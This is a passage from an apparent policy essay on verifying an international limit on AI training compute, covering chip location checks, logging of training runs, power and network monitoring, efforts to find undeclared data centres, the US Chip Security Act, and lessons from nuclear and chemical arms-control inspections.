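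The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals move more slowly in optical fibre and the chip takes time to compute its reply. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the radius. If several servers time the reply, the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

The owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away but can't make it look nearer, so the method can prove that a chip is close to a trusted server, not that it is far from one. An exporter who wanted to show that chips were still in Malaysia would need a server nearby and a reasonably fast connection.

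Someone who extracted the secret key could cheat by putting it in another computer near the server, having that computer send the replies, and moving the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this the main security problem with location checks, and MIRI notes that current chips weren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. A smuggling ring might find this too difficult, but a government probably wouldn't.

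Avellar suggests using delay checks first and sending inspectors only if something looks wrong. The checks can't track chips during shipping and storage, before anyone has switched them on. Video tours cost less than visits, but an owner could stage one or fake the footage with AI.

### Checking what a chip has computed

The idea of inspecting the chips' past work in detail comes largely from Shavit's paper. His scheme would go roughly as follows:

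1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the work and copies the model weights in the chip's memory. The owner keeps this copy. The firmware records only a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the copy and doesn't reveal its contents.
2. For every training run, the owner keeps a transcript containing the training data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way. Inspectors initially receive only hashes of it.
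3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. The owner has to match every hash to a transcript. Inspectors have a few short segments of that run repeated, and check that each one ends close to the next saved version of the model.
5. Once they accept a transcript as genuine, they can work out how large the run was and whether it broke the rules.

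One chip usually holds only a slice of a large model, but a slice can contain billions of numbers. Their exact values depend on the data and settings that produced them, so if an owner handed over the transcript of a harmless run instead, it would lead to different numbers. The copying has to happen at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

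Inspectors wouldn't necessarily see the model or its data. Shavit proposes rerunning the segments on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks. The owner would load the transcript there, and the inspectors would learn only whether it passed. An owner who didn't want foreigners in the building could also remove the storage from a server and send the chips to a neutral site.

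The weakest part is repeating the training steps. Tiny hardware differences make two repetitions of the same steps gradually diverge, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. When Shavit wrote, researchers had already published attacks on proof-of-learning, an earlier version of this technique. His version has to withstand a stronger forger, who knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more than the run cost. He left a provably secure method as an open problem.

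Inspectors have some partial defences. They can keep some tests secret, so that a forger doesn't know every test a fake must pass. They can require every run to start from random weights generated in a known way, which stops an owner from presenting one long run as many short ones. They can also make owners commit to their data and settings before training starts. However, Shavit doesn't see how to extend this last defence to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes, and developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

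AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to detect whether a chip was training a neural network. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some of the chips from logging. The scheme could then show that no forbidden training run took place on the monitored chips, but the exempt chips would need some other check.

### How many chips inspectors would have to sample

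Suppose a fraction f of the chips have taken part in a forbidden run, and that inspecting any one of them would expose it. A chip chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − f. If the inspectors choose s chips independently, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − f)^s. The chance of catching at least one misused chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1 per cent of the chips are misused, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. That chance is almost the same whether there are 30,000 chips in total or 30 million.

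This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number of chips a cheat needs does not depend on how many exist. About 32 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI limit, in a year. That is 1 per cent of a stock of 3,200 chips, but only about one in 630,000 of the world's 20 million.

Shavit accounts for this by replacing f with the share of the total chip stock that the run requires, multiplied by the probability that a misused chip has recorded at least one incriminating hash. If a chip makes a copy every ten days on average, that probability is about 95 per cent over a month. The table applies his method to the present stock, treating every chip as an H100 and assuming the forbidden run lasts a year. The target is a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within a month of its end. The last column uses his guess that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year.

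| Limit on training | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 32 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 150,000 | 150 |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | 32,000 | 1,500 | 2 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. Policing MIRI's limit this way would take over five times as many inspectors, still a small organisation by government standards. At Aguirre's limit, the sampling would be trivial.

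The real numbers would be higher because newer chips are faster than the H100, so a cheat needs fewer of them. If all the chips were three times as fast, inspectors would have to examine three times as many. Only copies made after a run has passed the limit are incriminating, so the calculation covers only runs that reach double the limit. It also treats all the world's chip owners as a single pool, because several firms could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, either on their own or under one government's direction.

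Visits wouldn't be necessary if inspectors could trust the logs that chips sent in remotely. Shavit thinks remote logs might deter most owners from cheating, but someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its security. Most such attacks leave physical damage, so inspectors would still need to examine some chips in person.

### Watching from outside the chip

Inspectors could also learn something about a chip's work without reading its memory. Training tends to draw a lot of power steadily for a long time. BLOOM, an openly published language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That averages 150 kilowatts. Cloud companies already meter their electricity and keep billing records of who rented which chips and for how long.

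Software can use such measurements to guess what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network traffic and processor activity to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the data came from owners who had no reason to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised work. Nor has anyone published the false-alarm rate of detecting training from power use alone. Even a 5 per cent rate would give inspectors 50,000 false alarms for every million harmless jobs.

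Scher and Thiergart describe a more demanding approach called compute accounting. The owner of a data centre lists all the work its chips have done, inspectors verify the list, and the owner shows that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run. How much time the owner must explain depends on the limit. A thousand H100s can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so to rule out a run of 10^24 the owner would have to account for about 97 per cent of the chips' time. With 100,000 H100s, the figure rises to 99.97 per cent. Power measurements are unlikely ever to be that precise. Under a limit of 10^27, the owner of the smaller data centre would have nothing to account for, since its chips couldn't reach the limit within a year.

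Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange very large updates to its weights, whereas a finished model mainly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still run chatbots, but they couldn't efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

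This would work well for a high limit. A low limit would require much smaller groups, closer to the 16 chips in the MIRI draft, because 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about three months.

Inspectors could also put monitoring devices on the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the work the owner has declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that some such devices could be fitted to existing chips. These devices would detect disguised work better than a power meter would, but they would handle much more sensitive data, so both sides would need to be sure that the devices leaked nothing.

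The simplest method is to send inspectors and install cameras. Inspectors can count the chips, check the wiring and look for tampering, and cameras can show whether anyone removes hardware between visits. None of this requires new technology. Inspectors can tell from the chips and cabling if a data centre is incapable of a large training run, but they can't tell what the chips are computing.

### Building the meter into the chip

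In principle, an AI chip could count its own operations and report the total. Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest uses counters that H100s already contain, but these exist to help programmers find faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the firmware. The second, by James Petrie, spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which tracks an allowance of computation. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about half a per cent of an H100. The third puts a separate processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof case, to monitor everything that passes. The case is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but anyone who breaks into it defeats the whole system. Some of these designs could also shut a chip down.

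None of these is close to ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the separate processor in under two years, then attach it to existing chips without waiting for old hardware to wear out.

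### How much the inspector learns

These methods vary greatly in how much they reveal. The table starts with the most revealing.

| Method | What the inspector learns | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of code and data | Everything about the run, including trade secrets and any personal data in the training set | Possible now, if the owner agrees |
| Billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Cloud companies already keep them |
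| Visits and cameras | How many chips there are, how they are connected, and who comes and goes | Possible now |
| Power and network measurements | How busy the chips are and roughly what kind of work they do | Usable for rough checks, unproven against disguise |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated, but vulnerable to key theft |
| Repeating segments on a trusted cluster | Whether the declared run is genuine and legal | Needs research, and a cluster both sides trust |
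| Cryptographic proof | Whether the declared run obeys the rule | Too slow for the largest runs |

The two methods at the bottom would give the inspector little more than a verdict, but they depend on different kinds of trust. A trusted cluster handles the owner's real data, so both the owner and the inspector have to believe that nobody has tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". A cryptographic proof avoids the need for a shared cluster. It is a piece of data that lets anyone confirm a statement, such as "this run used fewer than 10^24 FLOP", without learning anything else about the run. When Shavit reviewed such techniques in 2023, they slowed computation too much to be useful for cutting-edge training, and Ansari still puts them among the least mature tools.

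Even a perfect proof would cover only the run the owner chose to declare. It couldn't show that the same chips hadn't trained something else the following week. Inspectors would still need a registry and some way to account for the chips' time. Privacy-preserving proofs would therefore make inspections less intrusive but wouldn't replace them.

### What is ready

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose combining six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices, which are network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The researchers intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six. If each layer caught only half of all violations, and their failures were independent,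 together they would catch 98 per cent. That independence is hard to achieve, though, when a single government may control the data centre, its staff and the local police.

The layers that rely on people would need fairly little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so it is a poor fit for a limit as low as MIRI's.

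In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared data centre, vetted by all sides, to carry out confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

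The two views are closer than they look because they start from different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and argue that inspectors who can enter data centres can often do without the missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including secret military uses that no state would show a foreign inspector. A government frightened enough to admit inspectors could have a crude system quickly, while one that insisted on secrecy would have to wait for better tools.

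Location checks are further along than any method of examining the work chips do. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated them on Nvidia H100s, and Avellar counts them among the measures the United States could introduce in about a year. On-chip metering still lacked a working prototype in the research that Ansari reviewed in April 2026.

Waiting is also risky. Ansari points out that hardware controls are practical partly because so few companies make advanced chips, and that this may not last. The industry could become too dispersed to monitor before the controls are developed and widely adopted.

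### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some tracking of AI chips, mainly to stop smuggling into China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden destination.

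The mechanism could be much weaker than that sounds. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill allows location signals, inspections of facilities, or a company's own attestation. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that any one of the options would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman also objects that the audits in the text are "periodic" rather than random. This is a good point, because an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand, and the sampling calculation works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will pick.

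By July, Senate leaders planned to attach the bill to the annual defence act, along with two others that would restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that a scandal involving Nvidia made passage more likely. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to include them. Congress still had to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

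Nvidia's position on tracking has been unclear. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could do it, Newsroom America reports. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. At the end of November, according to Faisal, Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States who rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips for US government audits. The company evidently considers some form of tracking feasible.

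Tracking the hardware doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country over the internet. A US rule of November 2026 addresses this kind of remote access, and one of the bills attached to the defence act would too. Enforcing such rules requires knowing who is using the chips as well as where they are. Avellar expects that cloud companies might then check whether a customer's stated purpose fits its actual business, as exporters can with buyers.

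None of this polices training runs. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad, not those in American data centres, and it would establish where a chip is rather than what it computes. It could still give officials practice with registries and location checks, and Avellar argues that export controls are a good place to test methods a later treaty might use.

### The dispute over backdoors

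Buyers don't want a chip that reports its location to a foreign power. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider track or disable its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

The suspicion is hard to dispel, whether or not it is justified, because a chip's owner can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing beyond answering location requests. American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Shavit also considers the reverse danger, that a manufacturer might help the owner cheat by building in a secret way to turn off the logging.

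Publishing the designs would help, because rivals could study them for traps. Shavit mentions OpenTitan, an open-source security component from Google, and a similar one called Caliptra that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft had agreed to adopt. Rivals would still need to know that the factory had followed the published design, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an unsolved research problem. Rivals may find it easier to accept monitoring devices outside the chip, because both sides could vet them and neither would have to trust the other's processors.

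Unlike the American bill, a treaty would also be mutual. Chinese officials have little reason to accept a tracking system that only the US government can read, but they might accept one that also showed them where American chips were.

### What it would mean for ordinary people

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, claims that location checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". This is largely right for the location signal alone, because the rough position of a chip in a data centre reveals nothing about the people using it.

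Personal computers would stay outside the other schemes too, at least at first. Shavit leaves them out because policing them would mean surveillance of individual citizens, which he considers "highly unacceptable". Most people would never own anything in the registry. The schemes would directly affect data-centre staff, who would work under cameras, and customers who rent large numbers of chips, who would have to identify themselves. Some small projects would also have extra paperwork, because one hash can't show whether it came from a large run or a small one. Shavit's scheme therefore requires owners to keep transcripts of every run on the monitored chips, including legal ones.

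Monitoring poses a greater risk to the public's privacy when the chips are running finished models. An owner accused of secret training might say that the chips were only serving a chatbot. If inspectors checked this by repeating some of the chatbot's work, they would need its users' messages, which may include medical worries, legal problems and other private matters. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware monitoring could increase government surveillance if its designers are careless about privacy.

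Inspectors can avoid most of this. They could limit the connections between groups of chips, or check only which model was in a chip's memory, and neither requires access to anyone's messages. If they had to rerun some conversations, they could do it inside a sealed cluster that released only the verdict. But the cluster would still hold people's messages, and its protection would depend on whoever ran it. Monitoring declared chips need not intrude on ordinary people, as long as governments choose these methods rather than demand the logs.

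## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Anyone who keeps a data centre off the register doesn't need to fool logs, meters or cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such sites the weakest part of enforcement. They divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding the chips that are already somewhere else. They expect the first two to remain workable even under a low compute threshold. Both have a last resort, which the third lacks. If inspectors couldn't tell what a monitored site was doing, they could have its power cut off. If new chips kept going missing, governments could halt production at the few plants that make them.

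If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, the hidden stock couldn't grow, and inspectors would need to look only for chips sold before the agreement began. But tens of millions of those already exist, and the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus less on finding them than on monitoring declared sites.

### What satellites can show

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is the best sign of an AI data centre in overhead images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI site from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite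 images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment also indicates a site's size. The researchers used seven cooling towers on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit.

Smaller sites give fewer clues. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. That combination is unusual, because only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

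| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres with at least this much power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | No separate estimate | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 4 months | 320 years |

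The counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who put a 70 per cent chance on their range containing the true number of sites above 10 megawatts. They warned that they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. The times assume that every chip runs at the H100's rated speed.

The main evidence for a limit at about 10 megawatts comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s is based on this one analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at that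 scale, but someone who put in more effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to.

The limit could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. The limit is also on power, not computing. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 824 megawatts of computing equipment provide about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch's *Data Centers*. At that rate, 10 megawatts would run more than 12,000 H100-equivalents.

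All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Hiding it lowers the odds of detection, though no public research shows by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even one of 100,000, but they think the larger one would be hard to hide.

Satellites could do much to enforce Aguirre's ban, because anyone trying to break it within a year would need about 32 megawatts of power, well above the size at which the classifier worked. They would be nearly useless for finding the smallest sites that could break MIRI's ban, because such a site could look from outside like a container with air conditioning.

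### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, because so many worrying sites would look ordinary. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, and hundreds of existing data centres have more than enough power for them. If inspectors knew how many chips the factories had sold and where all the declared ones were, they could subtract the declared chips from the total to get the number still to find.

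Under the MIRI draft, national authorities would first collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors and compare them with the declared sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors see only samples of these records, so that companies wouldn't have to reveal all their customers to a rival country.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records which companies own AI chips, but not where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to estimate how many could be missing. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. (These totals are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.) Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million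 unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden site. The bound is very loose, because a million chips could be spread across a hundred sites of 10,000 each, and it holds only if the known owners are honest.

They also report that Epoch had placed 15 per cent of the chips in identified large sites. This figure is out of date. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counted 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that Epoch had located 5.2 million out of 20.2 million, or 26 per cent, by the end of March 2026. The share reached 44 per cent in September, across 86 sites, and 46 per cent on 3 December. The latest estimate has a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

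A small research group has roughly tripled its coverage in about a year, mostly from public sources, and a government with legal powers should do better. Outsiders can evidently study a big Chinese site without China's help. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes an estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of around 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre.

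But Epoch's sites are much bigger than the ones that would be hard to find. The 99 in its database in late November averaged about 160 megawatts of computing equipment. The researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or other databases, then confirm it with satellite images. Someone running a secret data centre would not announce it. Epoch's progress is therefore good evidence of how well outsiders can map the open industry, but much weaker evidence of whether they could find a 10-megawatt site that its owner wants to hide.

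### How exact the count would have to be

A site with 10,000 H100s would contain about 0.05 per cent of the 20.2 million. An account that was 99.9 per cent complete could therefore still miss two such sites. To reveal a single group of 16 chips, the MIRI draft's registration limit, an account could miss no more than one chip in about 1.3 million.

The total has also grown since that count, so 10,000 is now an even smaller share of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and that shipments of Google's TPU chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

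Public estimates are much less exact than this. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI corrected an error in April that had inflated the world total by 5 per cent, or around 1 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

Inspectors could demand serial numbers, so they should be able to track chips more accurately than Epoch, which has to infer sales from company accounts and press reports. Chips are also much easier to track than nuclear material, because inspectors can count them individually instead of measuring them in bulk. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers enough for a bomb.

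Records of chips already sold would still have gaps. Owners scrap broken chips, and new ones can wait weeks or months after delivery to be installed. At the end of 2025 Nvidia alone held inventory worth $21 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates. If owners had thrown out 1 per cent of the world's chips without keeping proof, inspectors would be unable to account for about 200,000, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 chips each. Most would be in landfill, but an owner hiding chips could claim to have thrown them out too.

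American export controls have tested in practice how many chips can disappear. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly reported cases add up to nearly 300,000, but many are unproven allegations. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which Epoch assumes is between 10 and 80 per cent.

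Smuggling on this scale casts doubt on any plan that relies on sales records, though a treaty might reduce it. Selling the restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so the smugglers had a large open market there. If China joined an agreement and enforced it, that market would shrink. But the chips already smuggled in would remain, with no accurate sales records to lead inspectors to them.

### Combining the methods

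How well each method works depends on who is hiding the site. When a company hides chips from its own government, officials can demand its purchase records, electricity bills and building permits, and a court can order a search. When a government hides a site from other countries, it controls those records. Foreign governments can still use satellites without permission, but they need access to the country's airspace to use aircraft and the electricity company's help to monitor power.

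Investigators would usually combine the methods in stages. They might begin by searching satellite images for buildings with unusual cooling. They could then check power records, because most commercial buildings use less electricity at night while a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. Purchase records might show that the tenant had bought servers and never declared them. Informants could also point to a building that nobody had suspected. An inspector would then go inside to check for AI chips.

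Scher and colleagues consider power records less sensitive than other intelligence, so countries may be more willing to share them. They also point out that burying a transmission line to a large site would require a long construction project, which satellites could see. But many legitimate businesses use a lot of power around the clock, including smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. The United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A load of 10 megawatts gives investigators a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the building contains AI chips.

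As with Baker and colleagues' six layers, several mediocre methods can add up to a good one. Suppose satellites have a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular site, power records 40 per cent and human sources 30 per cent. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

or 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual detection and power monitoring as independent, since a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of electricity. That may be true of two sites of the same size. But a smaller site has less cooling equipment, uses less power and employs fewer people, so all three methods get worse together.

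Suppose that half of all hidden sites are easy to find and half are hard, but each method's average chance of finding a site is the same as before.

| Site | Satellites | Power records | Human sources | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 50% | 98.5% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 30% | 63% |

The overall chance of detection falls from 79 to 63 per cent, and a cheat whose site is hard to find would face only a 27 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but the overall chance will also fall in practice whenever the sites that defeat one method tend to defeat the others.

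A search that finds nothing should reassure a government more if it had a good chance of finding a hidden site. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has such a site. If the search had a 79 per cent chance of finding it, a negative result should lower that estimate to 5 per cent. If the search had a 27 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent.

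Investigators could catch more hidden sites by following up weaker signs, but they would disturb more innocent people. A site with 100 H100s uses about 100 kilowatts, which would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States. If a computer search wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 to visit, many of them hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would use around 19 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars. A search of power records for a load that small would cover corner shops and some private houses.

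### Challenge inspections

The last stage is often a challenge inspection, in which one country names a place it suspects and inspectors go there at short notice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections. These can be fairly limited, because inspectors don't need to read any files to see whether a building contains racks of AI chips. The owner could also cover unrelated equipment beforehand, as existing arms-control agreements allow.

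Governments have been reluctant to demand inspections of one another. Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused country may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A government that accuses a rival may have to reveal how its spies work, may be accused in return, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is no good way to measure that.

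A country can also refuse to let inspectors in. In 1992 IAEA inspectors in North Korea took samples that did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. The following year the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites, but it had no way to force North Korea to agree. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How much assurance intrusion has bought

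The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a state can hide when there are no inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but didn't set up an inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they didn't learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

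Satellites were of limited help because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant. Similarly, a data centre that trains an illegal AI model can look identical to one that runs a chatbot. It is also discouraging that such a large workforce kept the secret for so long, although a closed dictatorship had advantages that most governments lack.

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same complex that the inspections did not cover. The routine inspections gave fairly good assurance about the declared material but almost none about undeclared work.

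After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. With help from defectors and foreign intelligence, they uncovered the enrichment programme within months and later dismantled it. But Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who were absent from the end of 1998 until late 2002. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, largely on the grounds that Iraq still had banned weapons. Searchers afterwards found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. Intrusive inspections had worked better than the invading governments believed, but they couldn't prove to a distrustful government that nothing was left. A false belief that a rival had a secret data centre could be similarly dangerous, because inspections might not dispel it.

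The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. These countries have to declare much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of nuclear sites and other locations, often with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The protocol provides considerably more assurance than the old system did, and it intrudes on almost nobody outside the nuclear industry and its suppliers.

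Inspectors enforcing a compute treaty would learn less from the same access. Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory may be able to identify long after the equipment has gone, but a training run leaves no comparable residue. If the owner removed the chips before the inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find only an empty room with a large power supply.

The START treaties between the United States and Russia gave each side a lot of assurance through limited access. They restricted long-range missiles and bombers, which are large and need distinctive bases, so each side could count most of them by satellite. Inspectors made short visits to declared military sites to check details such as the number of warheads on a missile. New START, the last of these treaties, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces and the missile industry would have noticed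 the inspections.

START could also tolerate small mistakes, because each side had so many weapons that a few hidden missiles wouldn't have changed the balance. The treaties didn't try to count every warhead in storage. People who want to ban superintelligence usually think one successful secret project could be catastrophic. If they are right, a compute treaty needs much more certainty than START did about objects that are much easier to hide.

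Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the problem by banning only the nuclear tests they could check from outside, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because seismologists couldn't always tell a small one from an earthquake and the Americans insisted on visiting suspicious sites. The Americans eventually asked for seven inspections a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspections as an excuse for spying and offered no more than three. The treaty required almost no intrusion and greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two countries later carried out more than a thousand underground tests.

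A compute treaty could make the same bargain by banning only training runs that need a site large enough to see. A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP comes close to this. It would leave much AI development legal, including runs 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and nobody knows whether that would be safe.

The test ban's supporters could hope to close the gap later, and to some extent they did. Seismology improved until a worldwide network could detect explosions of around a kiloton or less, and a 1996 treaty would ban underground tests too, though it has never entered into force. The signal from a nuclear test stayed much the same as the instruments improved, whereas better AI training methods keep reducing the size of the site that inspectors need to find.

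## Watching networks, researchers and other people

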